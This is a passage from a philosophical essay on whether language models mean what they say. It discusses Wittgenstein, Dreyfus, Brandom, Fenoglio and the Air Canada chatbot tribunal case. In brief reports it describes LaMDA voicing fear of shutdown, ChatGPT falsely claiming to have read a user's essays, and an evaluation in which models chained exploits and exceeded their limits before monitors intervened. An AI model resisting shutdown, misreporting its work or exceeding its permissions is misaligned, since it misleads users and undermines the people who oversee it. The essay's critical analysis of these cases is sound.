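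Lupyan does not draw this distinction, but his findings bear on it. He reports that base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, have enormous latent knowledge of language and the world but are poor conversation partners. The public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned version. In his preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to produce truly meaningless ones on request. Models seem to gain the ability to separate what is grammatical from what makes sense through fine-tuning, even on a small set of examples that contains no judgements of grammar.

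Since so little extra training is enough, prediction must already have taught the model most of what it needs, as one would expect on this view. But the model also had to learn to do something with words in response to someone, and it did not learn this from recorded usage alone. The philosopher Holger Lyre discusses part of what models gain from such exchanges with people as social grounding.

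## The view that there is no language without a form of life

Fine-tuning shapes a model only through more text and more scores. Many critics think this leaves out what matters most. They hold that people's words get their meaning from everything else people do. We talk in the course of getting hungry and tired, bringing up children, and hurting one another and making up, whereas a model has only the talk.

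The word "pain" illustrates this view. In remark 244, Wittgenstein asks how words come to refer to sensations and suggests one possibility. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and later sentences, which are new pain-behaviour. When the child says "It hurts", the words replace the crying and do not describe it. The lesson can start only because the child already cries when he is hurt, and because adults respond. Wittgenstein makes a more general claim in remark 142. If pain, fear and joy had no characteristic expression, our normal language-games would lose their point, just as pricing cheese by weight would if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

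A language model learns "It hurts" only from text, and it had no cry of pain for the words to replace. Critics can add that a chatbot that claims to be in pain is not even pretending. Wittgenstein asks in remark 250 why a dog cannot simulate pain. He says one could perhaps teach it to howl at certain moments as if it were in pain, but the surroundings needed for real simulation would be missing. People learn to pretend and to lie among others who believe them, doubt them and find them out.

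The argument applies to more than feelings. In remark 337, Wittgenstein places intentions in human customs and institutions. If chess did not exist, nobody could intend to play it. Words like "owe", "home" and "too late" also depend on how people live, because people have debts that somebody will collect, somewhere to go back to and limited time. A model can explain all three correctly, but on this view the explanation makes sense to us because we have debts and homes.

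### Sensations, thinking and the lion

People who hold this view usually cite three of Wittgenstein's remarks. In remark 281, asked whether he is saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour, he replies that only living people and what "resembles (behaves like)" them can be said to have sensations, to see or be blind, to hear or be deaf, and to be conscious or unconscious. He doesn't mention meaning or language. The words in brackets also make behaviour a fairly loose standard. In remark 284 he finds it absurd to ascribe a sensation to a stone, but says that the difficulty vanishes as soon as one looks at a wriggling fly. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021), a chapter on remark 281, describes a television sequence in which a giant squid's response to a threat immediately struck the writer as fear, though its body is very unlike ours.

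A chatbot has nothing that could wriggle or flinch, and its only behaviour is writing. Remark 281 does not settle whether it therefore lacks most of the resemblance to a human being, or whether writing makes it resemble us in a way that flies and squid do not. When someone objects in remark 282 that the pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, Wittgenstein answers that it can also talk, so he knew that talking makes a difference to what we are ready to say. He adds that ascribing pain to a doll is a secondary use of the concept, and asks the reader to imagine people who pitied only dolls. Someone who says they feel sorry for a chatbot may be using "sorry" in this secondary way, which depends on our pity for one another.

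The second passage is remark 360, which opens with the exclamation that a machine surely cannot think. Quoted alone, the exclamation looks like Wittgenstein's own claim, but he is examining it. He asks whether it is an empirical statement, answers that it is not, and says that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. In the previous remark, he asks whether the human body is a machine that can think, and answers that it comes as close as possible to being one. In *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma quote an earlier passage from the *Blue Book*, where Wittgenstein puts "Could a machine think?" beside "Can a machine have toothache?" and expects the reader to say that a machine can't have toothache. In both passages he is describing how we use the words, not reporting a discovery about machines.

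In 1988 the philosopher Gerard Casey tried to turn remark 360 into an argument, which Penco (2024) sets out in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*. In this argument, we may ascribe thinking only to human beings and to what is sufficiently like them, and machines are not sufficiently like them, so we may not ascribe thinking to machines. Casey points out that the second premise rules machines out for good only if it includes the claim that they can *never* be sufficiently like human beings, which is hard to know in advance. Without the "never", the premise is open to evidence, and "sufficiently like" is vague. Wittgenstein tells his reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool. Remark 360 cannot show that people who now say a chatbot is thinking are factually mistaken, though one can still ask what they are doing with the word.

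In the fragment that used to be the second part of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He imagines the lion talking and denies only that we would understand it, so the remark does not imply that a creature with another form of life could have no language. Just before this, he says that a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the people.

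A lion eats, sleeps, feels fear and looks after its young but has no words, whereas a chatbot does none of these things and can discuss a mortgage in terms that any borrower can follow. If we needed to share a form of life with something to follow its sentences, we would find the chatbot at least as baffling as the lion, and we don't. Like the traveller, though, we may follow every sentence and still have no idea what to make of the thing that produced it. The lion remark supports this point, but it does not show that the chatbot has no language.

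### Dreyfus and his successors

According to Penco, Wittgenstein at first treated the idea of a thinking machine as a category mistake, like giving a number a colour, but later became more ambivalent. Penco divides Wittgenstein's readers into antagonists, who use his work against artificial intelligence, and compatibilists, who see him as an inspiration for it. The antagonists include Rom Harré, who holds that human skills belong to the human world, and Stuart Shanker, who argues that a mechanistic picture of the mind leaves no room for the norms involved in calculating. Xu, a compatibilist, replies that Shanker's criticisms apply to older, rule-based programs but not to neural networks.

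The best-known critic is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He connected Wittgenstein's language-games with Martin Heidegger's account of human existence, and concluded that nobody can program a form of life. Marvin Minsky, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, thought that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was picking out which facts were relevant in a given situation, not storing them, and he thought no formal system could be directly sensitive to relevance.

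This objection had testable consequences, and it has not held up well. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, share much of Dreyfus's outlook, but they grant that models seem to know which facts are relevant in many situations, and they saw no reason to expect this ability to stop improving. In Dreyfus's defence, nobody programmed the models to do this, and he was himself enthusiastic about neural networks for a time. But he also held that intelligence requires understanding, and that understanding requires the common-sense background of an adult human being. Anyone who keeps those two premises and infers intelligence from intelligent behaviour must now conclude that the models have this background. Durt and his colleagues reject that inference, accepting that a machine can talk sensibly but denying that it therefore understands. This makes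 the view much harder to refute, but we can no longer use it to predict what a model will be unable to do.

Penco sides with the compatibilists, though he concedes more to the antagonists than most compatibilists do. If thinking is operating with signs, as Wittgenstein once put it, and understanding a language is mastering a technique, Penco finds it hard to deny that chatbots think. But he also lists differences in how people and machines learn. Children need far less language than models do, because they learn it in nonlinguistic situations. They begin with perception, emotion and physical contact and reach abstract ideas years later, while models start from technical and literary writing, which Penco calls the highest result of our civilisation. Models also group things in ways that even their makers cannot follow. He thinks these differences stretch our concepts of thinking and understanding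 almost to breaking point. The order of learning matters most for the present argument, because a model never had the early life on which our later words depend.

### The statistical outline of a life

Durt and his colleagues begin with an answer that GPT-3 wrote to a question in a survey about the Covid pandemic. The question was whether the respondent had had any experiences that seemed strange or unfamiliar. The answer describes growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus as unlike anything the writer had known.

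To explain how a model could do this, Durt and colleagues look at how people speak. A speaker usually starts with a vague direction rather than a finished thought, and each phrase allows some continuations and excludes others. Durt and colleagues compare the language she has inherited to a glove that many hands have shaped and that she slips into whenever she talks. In this way, people's experience influences the typical phrases and associations of their language. A model learns the "statistical contours" of all this sense-making from an enormous amount of writing and combines the patterns in new ways. People can make sense of the result because the patterns come from lives like theirs. They seem to see a living hand in the glove, but an electronic mechanism is moving it.

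In a conversation with a Google engineer, the company's LaMDA model produced text saying that it had "a very deep fear" of being shut down and had never said this out loud before. The engineer came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. Durt and his colleagues say that a computer pleading for its life, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an old cliché, and that the confessional tone is one too.

This explanation of LaMDA's confession is convincing, but it is less convincing for other things that models write, such as computer programs. A program has to run, so a familiar phrase helps only if it is also the right one. The authors also say that people talk in borrowed patterns much of the time, often without thinking, so the difference between the model and us must lie in the experience behind the patterns. They do not claim that no machine could have such experience, only that patterns explain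 the models' abilities better than understanding does. But the two explanations compete only if understanding is something more than those abilities, which Gubelmann denies. On Gubelmann's view, explaining how a model got its abilities does not show that it lacks understanding, just as explaining how children learn to read does not show that they can't.

### Co-text and context

Durt's later paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* (2025), is more exact about what models lack. Durt calls the text around a word its *co-text*. The word's *context* is the co-text plus everything else that bears on its meaning, such as the situation, the speaker's purposes, the moods and customs of the people involved and even the laws of physics. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. Durt argues that a model relates tokens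 only to other tokens and therefore has only co-text.

Christopher Manning, a leading researcher on language processing, has defended the opposite view with the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, but so, to some extent, does someone who has only heard that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, because the word now has connections to India, reeds and music. Manning concludes that to understand meaning is to understand such networks of connections, and that models learn meanings. Durt agrees that people can learn part of a word's meaning from other words, but argues that they can do so because they already understand some of those words. A person who knew every word only through its relations to the others would be like someone who knows no Chinese and studies the patterns of characters in a Chinese book.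 Even a baby with no words understands something of what others are doing, and a child can learn "cat" from a single cat because cats are already part of the child's world.

Durt accuses Manning of assuming that machines learn as people do. His own argument runs a similar risk, since the fact that people need some grasp of the world before they can learn words does not show that nothing could use words without it. His example of the Chinese book does not show this either. Its reader plainly fails to understand the characters, because he can do nothing with them, and in remark 269 Wittgenstein counts this as a criterion for not understanding a word. A model trained on enough Chinese can summarise the book and answer questions about it. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* replies to Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following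 rules. It concludes that the ability to hold unrestricted conversations and track their context over time would not prove that a system understood, but would make it harder to dismiss in advance as a mere manipulator of symbols.

According to Durt, sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because they would only give the model more data that relates to other data. Dürr, Segessenmann and Steinmann (2023), in *Meaning, Form and the Limits of Natural Language Processing*, similarly do not see the computer scientist Yann LeCun's design for a machine that would learn from sensory and motor contact with the world as a significant step towards human language. Durt's reason would count equally against people, because one could say that a brain gets only nerve impulses that relate to other nerve impulses. We say that people have a context because of what they do in the world, whatever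 form the signals take inside them. Suppose a robot brought the slab when the builder called, and took it back when he told it that he wanted a beam. To find out what the robot lacked, we would have to watch it on the building site, because we could not learn this from the format of its input.

Durt thinks the better question is how far co-text can make up for missing context, and he answers that it does so remarkably well. People supply much of the context themselves when they write a prompt or interpret a reply. The patterns in the co-text also come from writing that people used in meaningful situations, so much of the context has shaped them. He therefore thinks that "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Bender and others coined for language models, undersells them. Wittgenstein notes in remark 344 that we do not say of a parrot or a gramophone that it talks to itself, since neither can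 speak in the ordinary sense. But unlike a parrot, which repeats what it has heard, a model recombines text in ways that answer the question. Durt holds that any attempt to put the whole context into words must fall short. He does not measure by how much, but experiments can investigate this, at least for bodily knowledge.

Some critics make the simpler complaint that a model cannot understand "chair" because it has never seen or felt one. Gunkel (2025), in *Does Writing have a Future?*, calls this kind of thinking "logocentric", meaning that it treats language as an expression of a reality outside it. The charge does not apply to Durt, who says that our use of language has already shaped the world we talk about, or to Wittgenstein, who begins the *Investigations* by questioning the idea that words simply stand for things.

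### Understanding until proven otherwise

If readers supply part of the context, they can easily overestimate what the machine contributes. Bottazzi and Ferrario (2025) build on this point in *The bewitching AI*. They treat understanding as public, as something shown in how people communicate rather than a hidden state of a mind or a computer, so they can judge models without knowing what goes on inside them. They argue that communication takes more than regularity in the use of words. The partners must also keep the same points of reference, a constancy that requires them to agree in definitions and in judgments. Both this requirement and the word "constancy" come from Wittgenstein's remark 242, on measuring. Bottazzi and Ferrario argue that models lack this constancy because they cannot keep track of negations and contradictions through a dialogue.

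On this view, people tend not to notice that a chatbot doesn't understand them, because in a stereotyped exchange, such as reporting a lost parcel, they assume understanding until something proves otherwise. The assumption is sensible among people, since conversation would be impossible if everyone kept checking. Bottazzi and Ferrario call the result bewitchment, a word Wittgenstein used for what language does to our intelligence. The machine follows the usual patterns of language and the person blindly follows a familiar language-game, so they appear to be communicating. As models get better at stereotyped exchanges, users have fewer reasons to drop the assumption, and the illusion deepens. According to *Speaking to no one*, chatbots reproduce the coherence, responsiveness and sensitivity to context that we take in ordinary conversation as signs that somebody is there.

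People plausibly extend this trust to machines, as they did in the 1960s with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chat program. The claim that models lack constancy is harder to defend. An agent that works through hundreds of steps on someone's files has to keep track of which ones it has deleted and which ones the user told it to leave alone, and if it loses track, the user will find out. If a model kept its points of reference, including the negations, through every conversation, then by the public standard that Bottazzi and Ferrario adopt, a user who assumed that it understood would be right. Better models can deepen the illusion only if they improve at stereotyped exchanges and nowhere else, which becomes less likely as people give them more varied work.

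### How far the argument reaches

Nobody on this side denies that the words on the screen have a meaning. "It hurts" means the same in English whatever produced it, and Durt's account depends on people being able to understand a model's output, though he denies that the model understands it. The case is strong for "It hurts", which a child says instead of crying and which brings someone to help. It is much weaker for "plural" or "subordinate clause", since most of what people do with these words they do with other words. The argument shows that models lack the human use of many words. To show that models use words without any meaning at all, it would also need the premise that only a life like ours can give words a use, which is not in any of the three remarks. Dürr and colleagues deny only that models have a "human-comparable" language capacity. Mollema's *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's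 Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine* treats meaning and feeling as separate questions. It argues that models are language users in Wittgenstein's sense, though not full-blown ones, and that we should still resist the temptation to ascribe psychological states to them.

The argument also cannot rest on the claim that a model feels nothing inside. In remark 293 everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. If the word has a use among these people, the thing in the box plays no part in it, and the box might even be empty. A follower of Wittgenstein therefore cannot say that the word "pain" is meaningless when a model uses it because the model feels nothing. The argument has to rest on what others can see is missing. The model has no injury, no cry, and no face for someone to look into while comforting it.

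Whether the argument needs the biological reading of "form of life" depends on the words in question. The remarks on pain rely on biology, because the child cries before anyone teaches him anything. For "owe" and "promise" the cultural reading is enough, because the model lacks a place among people who lend money and keep their word. Durt and his colleagues need neither reading for their main claim, which is only that experience and activity shape language and that text records part of the result. The biological reading matters for the claim that no machine could ever have a language, but it makes that conclusion easy to reach by defining a form of life as something only organisms have.

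The view would face a serious objection if it also excluded some people. Wittgenstein asks in remark 315 whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain", and leaves the question open. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they learn the word, ask others where it hurts, and learn to check themselves for injuries. If understanding a word always required the matching experience, they would not understand "pain", and people born deaf would not understand "loud", which is hard to believe. Wittgenstein is more doubtful about the opposite case, life without words. In remark 342 he discusses Ballard, a deaf man who recalled wondering, before he had learned any language, how the world came into being. Wittgenstein does not know what to make of this, and asks whether Ballard can be sure that he has put his wordless thought into words correctly.

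Defenders of the view can reply that a speaker needs a life among others, not any particular experience. Someone who feels no pain still has parents who worry, and still cannot walk on a broken leg. A paralysed person who answers by moving one eye has a past, and people at the bedside who want to know what she needs. On this reply, these people have a language, but no single ability or experience can be the test of who has one. A language model lacks all of these things, which is a good reason to treat it differently from any human being. A machine that people brought up, relied on and held to its word would lack fewer of them. Neumayer, one of the compatibilists in Penco's survey, suggested against Dreyfus in 1986 that our dealings with robots might make them part of our form of life.

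## The view that models make moves in games only humans play

People use chatbots' replies in most of the ways they use one another's. They ask how to word a complaint, whether a rash needs a doctor or why a program keeps crashing, and they treat the replies as advice, answers or reasons to act. But if the advice is bad, the loss falls on the person who took it or on a company that has to compensate them, never on the chatbot. Some writers conclude from these two facts that a model's sentences are moves in our language-games, but that only people play the games.

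Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that we count a chess program's output as moves, although the program is not intentionally following the conventions of the game. Wittgenstein gives a reason for this in remark 33. He writes that a chess move depends on the circumstances we call playing a game of chess, and does not consist simply in pushing a piece across a board or in the thoughts and feelings that go with it. If he is right, a sentence on a screen can be advice because of its circumstances, for instance that a traveller has asked a question and intends to act on the reply. The circumstances also show who is playing, because if a program breaks the rules of a tournament, the organisers disqualify the people who entered it.

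Someone who holds this view can agree with Gubelmann that the models perform well, and with Durt that they have no life among us, without treating either point as decisive.

### Fenoglio's three conditions

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, gives the most systematic version of this view in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). He argues that people do communicate with language models, but that the norms rest entirely with the humans. Three conditions define this asymmetry. First, only the human receiver enforces correctness, judging whether an output is accurate, relevant or appropriate by standards that come from practices the model does not share. Second, only humans bear commitments and answer for the consequences when someone acts on an output. Third, an output has practical standing only if people take it up. An output that nobody reads has no standing, while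 one that somebody reads and rejects counts as a rejected move. Fenoglio holds that these conditions apply however capable the model is, although they are easier to forget when the model is better.

The idea of accountability comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Suppose an airline's clerk tells a customer that he may apply for a reduced fare up to 90 days after his flight. In Brandom's terms, she has undertaken a *commitment*. It commits her to other claims, such as that an application six days after the flight is in time, and rules out the claim that the airline refuses all applications made after the flight. The customer credits her with an *entitlement* to what she says because she works there and ought to know. If a colleague shows her a rule book that says otherwise, she has to defend the claim or take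 it back. Brandom calls keeping track of who is committed and entitled to what *scorekeeping*, and in an ordinary conversation everyone does it for everyone else. For him, a sentence's meaning lies in its role in this practice. According to Fenoglio, a model produces sentences that people enter in the score, but it keeps no score and has no entry of its own in anyone's.

Brandom explains why a model is not a player, but not how people can communicate with it. For that, Fenoglio turns to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who analysed communication as three selections. The sender selects a piece of information and a way of uttering it. The receiver then distinguishes the information from the act of uttering it and interprets both, a selection Luhmann calls understanding. Communication is complete once understanding occurs, even if the receiver's interpretation doesn't match what the sender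 had in mind.

The sociologist Elena Esposito argues that if the receiver completes the communication, an algorithm can take part without understanding anything, provided its output gives the receiver something to interpret. The output must therefore be neither random nor fully predictable, a quality she calls productive contingency. She does not conclude that algorithms mean what they produce or bear responsibility for it.

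Luhmann and Brandom are hard to combine, because Luhmann deliberately leaves aside whether an utterance is justified, while Brandom holds that nobody can take part in discourse without facing that question. Fenoglio assigns them to two layers. A model's sentences circulate, in Luhmann's sense, when people read them, respond to them and pass them on. They gain standing, in Brandom's sense, only when people assess them. Fenoglio admits that a strict follower of Luhmann would object, but separating the layers allows him to disagree with Bottazzi and Ferrario, who conclude from a model's failure to keep its points of reference that people only seem to communicate with it. He accepts that models fail in this way and replies that people keep the points of reference for both sides.

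### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what these conditions mean in practice. It concerns a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people who travel because of a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he looked for a flight to Toronto on the airline's website. Hong and Foster report in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the website's chatbot said customers could apply for the fare before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada's employees told him that the airline did not accept retroactive applications.

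Moffatt claimed $880. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's information was misleading, but it argued that the linked page had given him the correct rule. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's comment that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this. He found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024). He awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, roughly the difference between the two fares.

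Uptake is the easiest condition to identify in this case. Moffatt read the reply, took it as instructions for getting a refund, and paid the full fare relying on it. If he had closed the window without reading it, the reply would not have counted as advice.

Accountability also fell where Fenoglio expects, on the airline. Nobody brought a claim against the chatbot, and Rivers rejected the airline's attempt to distance itself from it. The legal ground differs a little from Brandom's picture, though. Rivers found that the airline had been careless with the information it gave a customer, much as it might have been with a misprinted notice. He did not hold it to the 90-day rule as if it had made a promise.

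It is harder to say who enforces correctness. Fenoglio says the receiver does, but Moffatt, the receiver here, believed a false statement. Air Canada employees corrected it using the airline's own rule, and a tribunal then decided how much compensation was due. People did set and apply the standard, as the view requires, but they were different people with different powers, and some of them worked for the sender. Knowing that accountability lies with humans doesn't help much if we don't know which ones. Fenoglio mentions those who endorsed an output and those who deployed it. Moffatt had endorsed the advice by acting on it, Air Canada had deployed the chatbot, and they disagreed about which of them should bear the cost.

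The case is limited evidence about language models. Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada* gives the tribunal's definition of a chatbot as an automated system that provides information to a person using a website, which also covers programs with prewritten answers. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This does little to weaken Fenoglio's argument, since he thinks his conditions hold at every level of capability, but the case cannot show that they will still hold as machines improve.

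### Whether the words meant anything

Both sides agreed that the chatbot's words were misleading, and it is hard to see how meaningless words could mislead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce have no meaning. They hold that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

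In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The word "bat" may refer to an animal or to a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that Sita's intention settles which. Suppose she thinks she sees the animal, while everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and takes her to be talking about that. They think most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have fixed the meaning, even though the other interpretation was more natural. They make a similar point about pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses. They conclude that if a model produces these sentences and intends neither reading, there is no fact about what it has said.

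They extend the argument to all words, because the conventions that apply to a string of letters are themselves a matter of choice. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can be the back of a car in Britain. They require only that speakers have an implicit intention, roughly a thought with a certain content that explains what the speaker says, because requiring theories about meaning would exclude small children. They find no such thoughts in a model. It receives numbered tokens, not words, and people use the same kind of network to process images and proteins. They argue that nothing in the numbers a model receives indicates that those numbers stand for language.

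They are mistaken in one of their reasons, that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the vector the model starts with, as with "slab". Stone and Stojnić cite studies showing that models do represent fine-grained word senses. Models therefore have the means to tell the two bats apart, though whether such a vector amounts to a thought about an animal is a further question.

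Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they use examples of human communication to argue that meaning doesn't require such intentions. Suppose someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz. She never intended to use the word "rats", so if meaning required that intention, her sentence would have been meaningless. In another example, a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

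On their account, a word's history makes it the word it is. A speaker picks up a word from other people, who picked it up from others, back to whoever coined it, and she uses that word when what she picked up helps produce her utterance. Models pick up words by a different process but from the same chain of users. So "Spain" in a chatbot's reply is the name of a country, while the same shapes left in the sand by waves would not be a word. A word used in this way has its conventional meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind.

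This also explains Sita's false statement. She used the word for the animal, and the explanation needs no separate intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that intentions are not sufficient for meaning, and Wittgenstein makes the same point in remark 510 when he invites the reader to say "It's cold here" and mean "It's warm here". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that intentions are necessary, and slips of the tongue are counterexamples.

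Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. They argue that rules of the language settle what a pronoun refers to, and they borrow the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as the wrong pronoun for Reagan, though a sensible speaker would obviously mean Thatcher. But Stone and Stojnić allow that other sentences have two structures. If Phil tickled Stanley and Liz poked him, "him" could be Stanley, with Liz joining in, or Phil, with Liz taking revenge. With a human speaker, one can ask which structure she produced. For a chatbot, the answer would have to lie somewhere in its processing, and Stone and Stojnić do not say how to find it. Some of a model's sentences may therefore be indeterminate in the way that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. This would not make all of them meaningless, and "within 90 days"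 does not have this problem.

Stone and Stojnić do not claim that a chatbot asserts or believes what its sentences mean. They attribute meaning to the sentences mainly so that people can criticize them. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced extravagant praise for a piece it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was actually reading her essays, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted a line she had not written. To call this reply false, one has to take its words in their ordinary sense.

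Fenoglio treats such errors, which engineers call hallucinations, as a mismatch between what readers expect and a process that never undertook to meet their expectations. The two descriptions are compatible if we distinguish a sentence's meaning from its standing. The sentence about reading every word was false, whatever produced it, but ChatGPT undertook nothing by producing it. Fenoglio sometimes fails to make this distinction, as when he writes that tokens have no meaning until people interpret them, a claim his view doesn't need. Remark 43 is about a word's use in the language, which stays the same whether or not anyone reads a particular sentence. For example, the words in an unopened letter have a meaning even though the letter changes nobody's score.

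### Pretending that somebody is speaking

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. They imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell the sentence about the bat. They say that Sita reads it by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, and that we do the same with a chatbot's outputs. They call the result *ersatz* meaning.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already worked out a similar idea in more detail. He argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. He relies on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which an object becomes a prop through the way people use it. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. People can also use make-believe to learn about real things. If someone says that Crotone is on the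 arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory argues that we can likewise learn that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou by imagining that a digital assistant is telling us so.

Mallory uses the theory to defend Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. The secretary had watched Weizenbaum work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory finds it more plausible that the secretary was imagining a listener than that she believed in one, since it is not rational to believe both that a program is an intelligent being and that it is not.

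It is less plausible that Moffatt was imagining anything while booking a flight. He did not need to picture somebody at the other end, any more than passengers do when they read an automatic sign at a station. It mattered to him that Air Canada had put the information there. If the words already have their conventional meaning, we do not need pretence to explain how people learn from them, though some people may still be pretending when they confide in a chatbot.

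Even then, believing and imagining may not be the only possibilities. In the fragment on psychology, Wittgenstein says of another man, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," and adds that he is not of the opinion that the man has a soul. Such an attitude shows in how we look at someone, answer him or feel embarrassed in front of him, usually before any question about our beliefs comes up. The secretary's wish for privacy may have been an attitude of this kind, learned among people and carried over to the machine. That would explain why knowing how ELIZA worked did not remove it. But the attitude does not make the program a partner in the conversation, since people can also feel embarrassed in front of a portrait, which cannot see them.

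The philosopher Pete Wolfendale places models closer to the players. Belshaw summarises his argument in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, a title taken from Wolfendale's description of them. People can talk meaningfully about black holes or the stock market without first-hand experience because they rely on communities of experts, and models may pick up some of this socially grounded content from human language. Models lack communicative goals, but Wolfendale compares their outputs to rumours, which people can interpret, question and trace even though they come from a diffuse social process.

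The comparison with rumour suits a program that draws on millions of writers. It works less well for accountability, because a person who passes on a rumour has a reputation to lose, whereas with a chatbot the reputation at stake is that of the company running it. Wolfendale thinks current models also differ from people in that we can ask people for their reasons, and their views may change as a result.

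### Whether behaviour could show that a model is a player

Models now give reasons when asked and revise their answers when someone objects. Fenoglio holds that no such behaviour, however capable the model, could show that it takes part in the game as a player. On his account, a speaker who undertakes a commitment occupies a position in which others can challenge what they say, sanction them and withdraw their entitlements. He argues that behaviour is the wrong sort of evidence for occupying a position, and says he set up the criterion this way on purpose.

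Part of this is the familiar truth that knowing how to do a job doesn't give someone the position. Someone may know the law better than any judge and still not be a judge, because nobody has appointed her. A recording of her legal arguments would not show whether anyone had. Similarly, a model may explain refunds better than an airline's clerks do and have no power to grant one. Whether a model has that power is a fact about commitments that people can discover, which helps to explain why the tribunal could settle Moffatt's claim without investigating how the chatbot worked.

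Drawing on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, Fenoglio also argues that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule correctly. But a chatbot in use isn't isolated. People question it, correct it and take its owners to court. The argument is a reason to look at the practice around the machine, but it doesn't establish in advance what position the machine has there.

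Two of the conditions distinguish models from people less sharply than Fenoglio suggests. Human speakers depend on uptake too, since a warning fails if nobody hears it. As for correctness, a programmer whose model reports a mistake in her code may look, agree and fix it. Fenoglio can say that she decided to accept the correction, but she would also have to decide whether to accept a colleague's. Where models check one another's work or settle on conventions among themselves, Fenoglio replies that humans assess the results later. But managers also assess their employees' work later, and nobody concludes from this that the employees are not taking part in the language-game.

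The difference is much clearer on accountability. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in July 2026. During an evaluation, models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and exceeded their intended limits before human monitors intervened. He calls this unsupervised execution rather than autonomy. People had set the goal and configured the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach.

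In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts and repairs its output in ways that keep an exchange going. It owns norms only if it treats its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. Leighton thinks models respond to norms without owning them, and that this is enough to make them participants of a limited kind. He objects to theories that make a favourite requirement a condition of participation and so exclude models by definition. In his view, a requirement should be included only if it helps with the question at hand.

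Accountability is essential for deciding who should pay for wrong advice, but it does little to settle whether a chatbot used the word "refund" correctly or to explain why its other answers were useful. If Fenoglio reserves the word "participant" for those who can be held to account, then his claim that models are not participants is partly a matter of definition. That definition is useful to a tribunal because it stops companies from blaming their machines, but it does not refute Leighton, who grants that models cannot be held to account and uses "participant" more broadly.

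Fenoglio says a machine could not gain the position he describes by becoming more capable, but he leaves open whether future institutions, such as new laws or customs, could give it that position. The defendant in the Air Canada case already had its position because of an institution. It was a company, and a company can sign contracts, owe money and lose a lawsuit only because the law allows it to. The parallel is imperfect because human beings act for a company and have to keep its promises.

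If people ever considered such an arrangement for machines, a machine's behaviour would be evidence about whether to grant it the position, though behaviour could not confer the position. Holding a machine to its word would be pointless if it lost track of what it had agreed to, or gave a different account of it each time somebody asked.

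## The view that models can join human language-games

Some writers think that language models are entering human language-games informally, much as children do, and that they have already made some progress. A child's family talk to her, do some of what she asks and correct her words, and after a few years nobody doubts that she is taking part, though no institution has appointed her as a speaker.

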